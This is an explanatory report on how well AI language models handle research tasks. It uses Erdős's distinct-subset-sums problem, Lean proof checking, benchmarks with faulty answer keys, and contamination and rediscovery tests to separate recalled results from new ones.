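# Which research tasks remain hard for AI systems, and why original research may resist automation

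## What does research at the edge of knowledge consist of?

Research is the attempt to establish something that nobody has established before. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in it, mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write text and computer code. These models answer most exam-style questions that experts can already answer, and during 2026 they began to settle questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. But solving a problem that somebody has already stated is only part of a researcher's work, and a system may do that part very well without being able to do the rest.

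A research project involves roughly seven kinds of work. Researchers choose a question, learn what others have found out about it, and form a concept or a hypothesis, meaning a guess definite enough to turn out wrong. They then choose a method, carry it out, check the results, and explain them so that others can use them. Projects often return to earlier steps. A failed calculation may send researchers back to the hypothesis, or explaining a result may lead to a better question than the original.

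In this report, a closed-answer question is one where the person asking it already knows the correct answer, so anyone with the answer sheet can mark a reply. An open problem is a question that the expert literature has not settled. Recall means giving a result that was in the system's training data or in a source it could look up. A new result is a true statement, or a working object such as a program, that was not already in the literature. A new idea is a new concept, method or theory, rather than a new arrangement of known ones.

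A result can be new without containing a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that solutions to open problems often combine techniques experts already knew, and that a small adjustment everyone had missed may solve even a famously hard problem. There is also a wide range of work between recall and new results, in which a system works out for itself something other people already know.

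### One problem, from recall to discovery

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects and numbers his questions. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he later called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

Erdős was interested in sets of positive whole numbers where no two selections from the set have the same total. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ possible selections, including the empty one, because each number is either in or out. The set {1, 2, 3} fails because 1 + 2 = 3. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works because its 16 selections give every total from 0 to 15 exactly once, which is the principle behind binary numbers. The problem is to find how small the largest number in such a set can be. Powers of two give a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of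 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that nobody could improve on this by more than a constant factor, meaning that there is a fixed number c greater than zero such that the largest number is always at least c × 2ⁿ. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, as Hasratyan and Ruszinkó (2026) recount in *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*.

A short counting argument, given on the open-problem site SciLag (2024), explains why 2ⁿ is the natural comparison. The 2ⁿ totals must all differ, and none can exceed n times the largest element, so the largest element must be at least about 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Leo Moser later raised this lower bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. The conjecture was that it could be raised further, to a constant times 2ⁿ.

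A model that can state the conjecture, the prize and the bounds is recalling what it learned from text. This is useful, but it is little evidence of what the model could discover.

The next level takes a little work. Is 8 really the best possible largest number for a set of four? There are only 35 ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 7, and trying them turns up {3, 5, 6, 7}. Its totals are:

- picking no numbers: 0
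- picking one: 3, 5, 6, 7
- picking two: 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13
- picking three: 14, 15, 16, 18
- picking all four: 21

The sixteen subsets of {3, 5, 6, 7}, counting the empty one, all have different totals. The largest number is 7, whereas the powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} need 8. No set with a smaller largest number works, because each of the 15 four-number sets drawn from 1 to 6 has two subsets with the same total. Anyone with a pencil or a ten-line program can find {3, 5, 6, 7} without having seen it before, so finding it doesn't depend on recall. The result isn't new, though, because John Conway and Richard Guy published a rule in 1968 that produces this set and one for every other size.

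Conway and Guy's rule begins with the sequence 0, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 84. Powers of two come from repeatedly doubling the last term. Conway and Guy also doubled it, but from a certain point on they then subtracted an earlier term, so 7 is 2 × 4 − 1 and 13 is 2 × 7 − 1. Subtracting each earlier term from 7 gives a set of four numbers, 7, 6, 5 and 3. Finding the rule was a bigger step than finding the set, because searching soon becomes impractical. *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums* (Notik, 2026) reports exact answers only up to ten numbers, where the smallest possible largest element is 309, compared with 512 for the powers of two. Until 2026, the record for large n belonged to the sets in *A construction for sets of integers with distinct subset sums* (Bohman, 1997), whose largest element is below 0.22002 × 2ⁿ.

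None of these improvements disproved the conjecture, because 0.22002 is still a constant. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then disproved it in a benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom had assembled from open Erdős problems. The proof shows that for any fraction, such as a millionth, once n is large enough there is a set of n numbers with all its totals different whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ, so no constant c works. One such set is enough to supply all larger sizes, because doubling every number in it and including 1 as a new member gives a set one larger. For example, {3, 5, 6, 7} becomes {1, 6, 10, 12, 14}. The doubled numbers have only even totals and including the 1 makes a total odd, so all the totals are still different. The largest number and 2ⁿ both double, so their ratio stays the same.

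The proof does not specify how many members are "enough". Notik reports that Carlos Toledo has since repaired that part of the argument and produced an explicit set of 1,701 numbers whose largest element is 0.217967 × 2ⁿ. This only slightly improves on Bohman's result. How fast the largest element must grow is still unknown, but the answer lies somewhere between the Erdős–Moser lower bound and the old conjecture.

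Adamczewski and Bloom leave open whether the disproof contains a significant new idea, since experts can take a long time to tell one from a repackaged old one. If two selections have the same total, cancelling the numbers they share leaves a combination of the numbers, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, that comes to zero. This turns the problem into one of linear algebra, which Astra's argument uses. It builds a sequence of ever larger matrices (square tables of fractions) whose determinants, a measure of the volume that the rows span, shrink towards zero, and converts these matrices into the sets. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points, and found that more natural. Reuse is some evidence of a new idea. Within the month, Costa (2026), in *A Negative Answer to the Erdős-Sárkőzy Question*, had used the construction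 on a related problem about sets that never have three evenly spaced totals. Erdős and András Sárkőzy had asked whether the largest element of such a set must grow like 3ⁿ, and Costa showed that it need not.

The work on problem 1 divides fairly neatly into the seven steps. Erdős chose the question, Bloom picked it out again 95 years later, and several generations of mathematicians produced the results there were to learn from. Astra had to decide whether to try to prove or refute the conjecture, find a method and carry it out. A program checked the result. The explaining has barely started, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe their expositions as placeholders until experts write a proper paper.

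A person can shape a result by choosing the questions even when an AI system does all the proving. *Improved bounds for non-vanishing transversals* (2026) credits all its new mathematical arguments to GPT-6 Astra and records how they came about. On 2 October the author asked the model for the best possible bound on a certain probability. The next day the author pointed it towards an approach from recent work on another problem, and Astra produced an improvement for some cases. The author asked how this affected a second quantity the paper studies, an average, and Astra replied that it had no effect. The author then told it to improve the average directly, which led to the paper's main theorem. Without that request, the paper would have been different and weaker.

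### How a current system comes by its abilities

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts these strengths when the network's predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The sources include web pages that OpenAI collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, academic and patent repositories, text generated by earlier models, and examples of real office work that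 OpenAI made with experienced professionals.

The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training material, so it determines whether a model could have seen an answer in training. The date can be imprecise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for software developers, lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, but the training summary mentions some data from as late as 6 August. The difference doesn't matter for problem 1, because nobody had a proof or a disproof in August either.

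Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but does little to teach it to use that knowledge carefully. In the second stage, post-training, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, developers can base it on whether the answer is verifiably correct. One could train a model this way on small versions of Erdős's problem. The model proposes four numbers, a program computes the 16 totals, and the model is rewarded if none repeats. Nobody has to know the best set in advance. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and let them use more computing time on harder questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science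 to these techniques.

The third ingredient, added after training, is the set-up that turns a model into an agent. An agent works through many steps with tools such as code, search or other copies of itself. For the attempt on problem 1, Astra had a command line, a text editor, software for algebra and programming, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It could keep notes and hand parts of the job to sub-agents. It worked autonomously for 27 hours, meaning that no person steered it between the first instruction and the final answer. Adamczewski and Bloom doubt that these tools explain the success, because in an earlier test on other conjectures, agents with the library or a more elaborate system for delegating work did no better than a basic agent with minimal tools.

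### Lean and the cheap check

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to test. For example, adding up the 16 totals of {3, 5, 6, 7} quickly and reliably shows that the set works, whoever proposed it and however they found it. Computers are well suited to such problems because they can make thousands of bad guesses quickly and keep the one that passes.

Most open problems are not like that, and Erdős's is like that only for small sets. A set of 1,701 numbers has 2¹⁷⁰¹ selections, a number with 513 digits, so nobody will ever list the totals, and an argument has to replace the list. Showing that no better set exists is even harder. Notik proved that 84 is the smallest possible value for the largest of eight numbers, even when fractions are allowed (with totals at least 1 apart), and the proof used a computer to rule out 56,392,876 separate cases. The conjecture itself covers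 sets of every size, so only a proof can settle it. People have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which is slow and lets mistakes through.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that is easy to check. A small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A large public library, Mathlib, supplies standard definitions and theorems. In the benchmark, Astra received the conjecture as a Lean statement and had to prove or disprove it. A separate program then confirmed that the submission proved exactly the statement set, assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passed the kernel's check a second time. A proof that passes these checks can be trusted whether a careful mathematician or an error-prone machine wrote it.

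Formalizing a proof requires writing everything out. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) estimated in March that this takes five to ten times the effort of writing the proof in the ordinary way, but agents now do a good part of the work. Some arguments also depend on standard theorems that Mathlib lacks, which the author must formalize first.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. An error in one definition can make a deep conjecture trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of the trivial version. For this reason, Bloom read every statement in the benchmark that a machine had translated into Lean. Lean's kernel also doesn't check whether a proof improves anyone's understanding. Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, write that readers look for a causal story in a good proof, one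 that shows which parts contribute most to the argument, which are surprising, and which are routine. Readers use that story to judge where else the method might work. Astra's proof had already passed Lean's checks when Bloom began to work out why the result was true.

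## How well do AI systems answer expert questions whose answers are known?

Most expert questions aren't written in a form that the proof checker Lean accepts, so researchers usually test models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The best models now get nearly all such questions right when the answer follows from known theory by calculation or proof. In physics, most of the errors that graders attributed to the models were errors in the tests. The same models do much worse when the answer depends on the result of an experiment or has to be extracted from data files.

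### Two tests that ran out

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts with PhDs wrote to be "Google-proof", meaning that searching the web helps little. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on the Diamond version, which keeps the questions with the best-checked answers. The five other models in the same table scored between 92.6% and 95.3%, so the test now gives little information about which of them is better.

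FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, was much harder. Its problems are unpublished, and the model submits its answer, often a whole number or a formula, as a short Python program. Marking is automatic, and a lucky guess is unlikely. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks. In autumn 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving six of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, or 13%. A second run also solved six, though not all the same ones.

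Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the benchmark's 48 problems, or 31%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, but this access doesn't seem to explain the score. GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 5 of those 28 problems, compared with 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI.

FrontierMath had far more faulty problems than Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the share at 7% in the original release. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones out of the original 350, or 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch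 AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and deleted 7.

A wrong answer key counts a right answer as wrong, so the older scores were probably too low. If GPT-5 Pro would have done as well on the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems as on the sound ones, its true score was about 21%. That correction is far too small to explain the later gains. On version 2, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for Astra, whose score amounts to all but one of the 41 unpublished Tier 4 problems. Astra's score came less than a year after GPT-5 Pro's record.

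### Physics, where the answer sheets were wrong

For much of 2026, physics looked like an exception. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt, a benchmark of research-style questions from working physicists, and 47.3% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a large collection of hard academic questions. Physicists who used the models in their own work thought they were better than these scores suggested. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*

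For six physics benchmarks, researchers had a faculty member or graduate researcher in the relevant subfield find the cause of each model answer marked wrong. Of 308 apparent errors, 194 came from ambiguous questions or wrong official answers, 95 from marking software that rejected correct answers, and 19 from the models.

Marking software sometimes rejects correct answers. One question asks for the tension in a rope that ties three balls together while a fourth sits on top of them. The official answer is √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the software gave it zero. Faults in the questions are often subtler. A CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a small magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, though they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

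The experts repaired or discarded the faulty questions and re-marked the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over repeated attempts changed as follows.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Model's own errors among those audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 1 of 22 |
| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 3 of 56 |
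| PRISM-Physics (advanced) | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 0 of 74 |
| HLE, physics part | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 8 of 98 |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of condensed matter) | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 2 of 32 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 5 of 26 |

Bad marking can also change how models rank. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol initially ranked last of the three main models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol led, but by less than a point.

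The corrected scores in the first four rows may be too high, because the experts audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Discarding questions that a model failed tends to raise its score, and the audit would have missed any wrong answer that happened to match a wrong key. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the discarded questions correctly.

CritPt is better evidence because experts reviewed 56 of its 70 questions regardless of how the model had answered, and derived the solutions themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before the experts changed any of the wording. Even if it had failed all of the other 14, it would have scored about 66% overall, twice the published figure.

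The audit also affects how to read scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where OpenAI lists 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic. The experts discarded 86 of the 202 physics questions. An earlier audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which Ansari and colleagues cite, judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. Errors in the exam may therefore limit scores in this range more than the models' ability does. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now bases its overall ranking on newer versions of both sets, HLE-Diamond and a "Hard Subset" of CritPt v2.

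Some errors were the model's own. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol still got fewer than two of four attempts right, and found that the physics was often sound. In one, all four attempts correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added up their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, all four accepted that a system of electrons would superconduct, although the conditions in the question allowed a case where electrons cannot hop between sites. GPT-5.6 Sol was also inconsistent. It solved 94.4% of the corrected CritPt questions at least once in four tries but averaged 87.5% per try, and a user with a single answer doesn't know whether it is correct.

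Strong and weaker models now score about the same on ordinary university physics questions. On the university-level set in Feng, Zhao and colleagues' *Physics* (2025), Astra scores 90.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scores 88.2%. The two are far apart on a harder test.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) compiled a test of 50 unpublished calculations on subjects from fluid flow to quantum gravity. They asked specialists for the hardest problems in their areas whose answers were definite, easy to check, difficult to guess and impossible to look up. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the original answer no longer applied. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI could solve because they wanted a fair sample of research calculations rather than a set chosen to make AI fail.

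One problem is to find the Page time of a certain model black hole in four dimensions, which is the moment when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. An earlier paper did a similar calculation in five dimensions. A solver has to find that paper, work out what the tersely worded question means, and rewrite the equations for four dimensions. The new equations have no exact solution and cause problems at the end points, so the solver must also write a program that handles those points separately. A coauthor of the earlier paper took about a day to solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days before AI agents existed, and that only a few had both the physics knowledge and the programming skill.

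With web search and the ability to run code, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of $2.33 each. Without the web it solved 46, and wrongly called two of the others impossible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without the web. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 with the web, and another open model, GLM 5.3, solved 21. Weaker models made errors that an expert would have spotted quickly. On the black hole problem, GLM and Gemini 3.8 Flash copied the five-dimensional formulas from the paper and used them in four dimensions.

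The answer key again contained errors. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems, but when they went back to the specialists who had written the solutions, the specialists found subtle errors in their own work, and Astra's answers were right. For question sets of this kind, the model's answers may now be a better check on the question writer's solutions than the reverse.

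All five agents failed the one problem that Astra missed. It gives a curve and asks for a differential equation (a rule for how a quantity changes) that would produce it. The person who set the problem started from the equation, so the solver has to work backwards without knowing something the setter knew. The intended solution also departs slightly from the wording of the question. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers also face slightly imprecise data and have to guess at the underlying physics. It is only one problem, though, and it may just be unfair.

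The score of 49 out of 50 has several limitations. Each agent took the full test only once, so a difference of a few points could be luck. The expert times are estimates, not measurements of physicists working on the questions. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, so an answer could have leaked. The problems are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, in which someone has already chosen the question and known techniques are enough to answer it. Ansari and colleagues also gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them.

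### When the answer is a measurement

In a well-posed physics calculation, the question and known theory together determine the answer, and a model can often check its work by calculating the same thing a second way. But the person who asks how strong a new alloy turned out to be knows the answer because somebody made the alloy and pulled it apart. Theory may allow several outcomes, and more computing won't give a model a sample to test.

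*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 330 multiple-choice questions of roughly this type from materials research. Each question describes a real study and some of its evidence, then asks the model for either a result it has not been shown or the conclusion that the evidence supports. The questions draw on journal articles and on work, some of it unpublished, from 13 research groups in universities and industry. Specialists reviewed every question and checked that its wrong options were mistakes a competent colleague could make.

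In 232 of the questions, more than one option can be correct. A response earns full credit for exactly the right set of options, half credit for part of the set, and nothing if it includes any wrong option. The models worked without tools or web access. Astra scored highest among the general-purpose models, at 53.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%.

All five general-purpose models answered 105 of the questions exactly right, and none fully solved another 129. On 81 of those 129, at least three models gave the same wrong answer. This may be because models trained on similar literature share the same plausible but false expectations. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, and the physics audit makes that possibility hard to dismiss. Chen and colleagues took their answers from the source studies and acknowledge that these may contain errors.

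The systems usually erred by selecting incorrect options. On the questions with several correct options, 83% of the wrong responses included something that the study had not found, and about half contained every correct option plus at least one extra. Astra did this less than the others but more often left out correct options. In a question about copper alloys with added graphene, it worked out one contribution to the strength correctly, then declined to choose a figure for the total strength because none was "established". Chen and colleagues agree that the one contribution doesn't determine the total, so Astra's caution was scientifically reasonable, although it counted against it on the test.

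A model can know the mechanisms at work in a material without knowing which one dominates in a particular sample. On a question about carbon fibre in a plastic, Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all explained why a stronger bond between fibre and plastic need not give a stronger material, but only GPT-6 Sol picked the result that the laboratory had measured. Scores were 8.7 points lower on questions that require linking levels, such as predicting the strength of a whole part from the arrangement of its fibres, than on comparable questions about a single level.

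Training on specialist papers helps, up to a point. Chen and colleagues gave a small open model further training on millions of materials papers and raised its score from 36.7% to 55.4%. That put it about level with Astra, a far stronger model in general. Similar scores from two such different models are weak evidence that many of the remaining questions cannot be answered from the information given.

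### Marking open-ended answers

Models score lowest on tests in which they write a long answer and a grader marks it against a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models on two sets of questions. The Olympiad set has 100 short-answer questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written by former medallists and team coaches from international student competitions. The Research set has 60 tasks from working scientists, each meant to take at least three to five hours. Graders use a rubric to mark each research task out of ten, and seven is a pass. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set.

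Later models have done somewhat better on the Research half. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* listed 33.4% for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro in May 2026, and LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* gives 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark. Neither list includes Astra, so the best score today is probably higher.

Part of the gap between the two halves comes from how Wang and colleagues built and marked the Research half. They discarded or rewrote any research task on which OpenAI's internal models scored highly, which partly explains the low first scores, though they filtered the Olympiad questions in a similar way. They also expect the Research half to have a lower "noise ceiling", meaning that even an excellent answerer might not score near 100%.

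In one sample task that OpenAI published, the rubric rewards details that the question doesn't mention. The question asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a ring-shaped dye molecule affects its properties, and which method of synthesis makes the change possible. The rubric is based on one particular piece of chemistry. It gives a point for explaining how swapping sodium for potassium or caesium steers the reaction, and more points for the behaviour of versions of the ring with 16 and 17 electrons in its shared system. OpenAI's sample response discusses rings with 20 or 22 such electrons, so its general chemistry is reasonable but it covers the wrong molecules. A chemist who hadn't read the underlying work might lose the same points.

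GPT-5 marked the answers, and Wang and colleagues found that its judgements did not differ meaningfully from those of people using the same rubric. This suggests that GPT-5 applied the rubric reliably, but it doesn't show whether the rubric lists the right things. Problems with rubrics don't explain every failure, since OpenAI's review of the transcripts also found faulty logic, calculation errors, factual mistakes and poor understanding of niche concepts.

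The largest test of this kind is *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a set of 750 tasks that OpenAI developed with 173 scientists who had worked in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies. The tasks resemble requests to a colleague, such as interpreting data, designing an experiment or finding out why an assay failed. More than half come with files, such as images, spreadsheets or gene sequences. The rubrics average 25 criteria, and a response passes if it earns 70% of the points. The best of five models, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and 171 tasks were never passed by any model.

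GPT-Rosalind often earned partial credit on answers that fell short of the pass mark. It averaged 57.6% of the points, and on 109 tasks it earned at least half the points but passed less than one time in five.

Some of those points were hard to earn for reasons unrelated to biology. One sample task gives the model data from a slide of cervical cancer tissue and asks it to group the data, identify the cell types and recommend "the 1–2 most promising targeted therapies", which are drugs directed at a particular protein on tumour cells. Liu and colleagues' criteria for this task total 76 points. They reward naming five different target proteins and recommending drugs against two of them. Three points go to a remark about a type of drug not mentioned in the task.

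A response that does everything right but discusses only one therapy, as the task allows, earns at most 47 of those 76 points, or 62%, and fails. Liu and colleagues leave out further criteria, for the figures on the other proteins, but these are unlikely to raise the score enough to pass. This example may be unusual, since reviewers had checked that the rubrics required nothing beyond the task. But if it is at all typical, a fair share of the failures are answers that a sensible colleague would have accepted.

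A human score on the same rubrics would settle much of this uncertainty. GPQA included a human score. For LifeSciBench, 453 scientists reviewed the tasks and nearly all found them realistic, but their reviews don't show how well scientists would do on the tasks.

Even so, rubric grading alone can't easily explain which LifeSciBench tasks the models failed, because every task is graded with a rubric. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. The models did worst when they had to find the relevant evidence in a large file or a complicated figure and then use it to make a decision.

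GPT-Rosalind did better on tasks requiring judgement than one might expect, earning over 70% of the points on those about explaining findings and about connecting laboratory results to patients. It did poorly at producing exact objects, such as a DNA sequence or a chemical structure in a specified format, meeting 46.9% of the criteria. It improved on the earlier GPT-5.5 in most kinds of scientific judgement, but hardly at all in producing these objects.

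Astra may not have improved results much. OpenAI's September 2026 table lists it at 60.3% on a version called Gold v1, against 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These look like average scores, not pass rates. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Astra scored almost 15 points higher than Sol.

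## How can one tell a worked-out answer from a remembered one?

A correct answer doesn't show how a model got it. A model that gives {3, 5, 6, 7} as the best set of four numbers for Erdős's problem 1 may have tried the candidates one by one or read about Conway and Guy's rule, and it gets the same mark either way.

Researchers call a test contaminated if the answer to a question, or a close copy of it, was available to the system. Contamination makes a model look better than it would on questions nobody has answered. Checking the training data rarely settles whether a test is contaminated, because outsiders can't search the data and an answer may be worded differently or appear as one step in a paper about something else. Researchers have therefore looked for questions whose answers could not have been available to the model.

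### Unpublished questions

The obvious method is to leave the answers unpublished, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI also withheld some solutions from OpenAI, so it can check whether OpenAI's models learned the ones OpenAI has. If they did, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports mixed evidence for GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

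The same evaluation revealed a different weakness of secret answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint (a paper posted online before journal review) that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem did not know about the preprint.

Finding an obscure, relevant paper is a useful research skill, and a mathematician who solved the problem this way would deserve some credit. But Epoch AI wanted to know whether a model could do the work already done in the preprint, and finding the preprint is poor evidence that it could. The case also weakens a specialist's word that nobody has done something before, a common kind of evidence for novelty, because models have been trained on far more text than any specialist has read.

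First Proof is a set of research problems whose solvers had shared their answers with few people. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers, though a question can still reveal part of its own solution. In a February roundup that describes First Proof, Anthropic (2026) stresses the difference between solving a problem and carrying out "a well-hinted proof strategy".

A model may also remember the method when it can't remember the answer. Chandra and colleagues found that their physics agents scored only slightly lower without web search, and took this as a sign that the models had memorised much of the literature. That is plausible, but a model that could rederive the formulas it needed would produce the same scores. Physicists also use methods they remember, so this kind of recall seems harmless unless the aim is to test whether a model can invent methods.

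### Rediscovering the theorems of 2026

A rediscovery test asks a model to answer questions that experts settled after its training cutoff, without access to their results. In mathematics, *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) contains 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, including Erdős's problem 1, along with 90 that were still open. Each problem is stated in Lean, and a model's proof counts only if two independent checking programs accept it.

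Some of the 110 solutions are more certain than others. For 85, Yao and colleagues compiled a Lean proof or recomputed a finite object, such as a counterexample, that settles the question. Another 21 are supported by other evidence, such as a publication or a second proof, and four have not yet been verified.

A late solution date isn't enough to keep such a test clean. For 55 of the 110 problems, the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and OpenAI's models had a part in 46 of those. A newer OpenAI model may have learned from what an older one wrote. Yao and colleagues therefore also report each model's score on "clean" problems, excluding those its own family of models solved and those with solutions dated before its cutoff. They also found that at least 35 of the public files behind their problem statements contained the answer, and that comments in 47 of their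 own files hinted at it. They rewrote those comments.

The experiment tested seven agents on 40 solved problems and 10 open ones under three conditions. In the first, closed-book condition, an agent had Lean and Python but could not look anything up. In the second, it could also search papers and reference sites as they stood before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions had appeared. In the third, it had the live web. Each agent got one attempt of up to three hours per problem and condition.

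Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models typically gave up within about four minutes, and Sonnet often within thirty seconds. Yao and colleagues therefore reran everything, and whenever an agent stopped, they resumed its session and told it how much time was left. They continued until a proof passed, the time ran out or the agent stalled. Sonnet's closed-book score rose from 0 to 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 2 to 7. The table shows these longer runs.

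| Agent | Closed-book, of 40 | Closed-book, clean problems only | Live web, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 2 |

Agents gained from the live web mostly by looking up the answer. Across both rounds, they succeeded 181 times with the live web, and in 167 of those cases the agent had opened a page, preprint or code repository containing a known solution. Erdős problem 152 is typical. A Google DeepMind system had solved it, and the Lean proof had been public since April. None of the 28 attempts without the live web succeeded, while 11 of the 14 with it did, each time after the agent had opened the problem's page or a forum thread that links to the proof.

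The closed-book successes were few and mostly easy. The agents succeeded 53 times without the live web, including runs with the frozen library, but on only eight different problems. Three problems account for 44 of those successes, and people had solved all three with short constructions. Of the 21 problems that Yao and colleagues rated most important, the agents solved only one, in a single run. It was a conjecture by John Stallings about free groups, which a single finite object settles. The frozen library made no consistent difference, so a lack of background reading probably wasn't what held the agents back.

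These numbers probably understate what AI systems could rediscover. The test left out the strongest models, such as Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable. The three-hour limit was also short, given that Astra worked on problem 1 for 27 hours. An agent that found the right idea but couldn't finish the Lean proof in time scored nothing. The experiment still shows that a mid-range agent with a few hours and no web access rarely reproduces this year's theorems, and that a similar agent with web access can seem to reproduce them.

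An AI system can't recall an answer that nobody has found, which makes open problems attractive as tests. OpenFrontiers contains 90 of them, and *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compiles 82 in mathematics and theoretical physics. For 38 of the problems in OpenFrontiers, a single finite object would settle the question in one direction. For example, nobody knows whether a three-by-three magic square can be made of nine different square numbers, but anyone could check a proposed one in a minute.

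Open problems can get solved, though. Four moved to the solved side while Yao and colleagues were revising their list, including the question of whether ζ(5), the sum of 1/n⁵ over all positive whole numbers n, is irrational. In three live-web runs, the checkers accepted a proof of a problem that was still listed as open. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem without a published solution, so someone had probably already published one and the list was out of date.

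### Predicting findings in the other sciences

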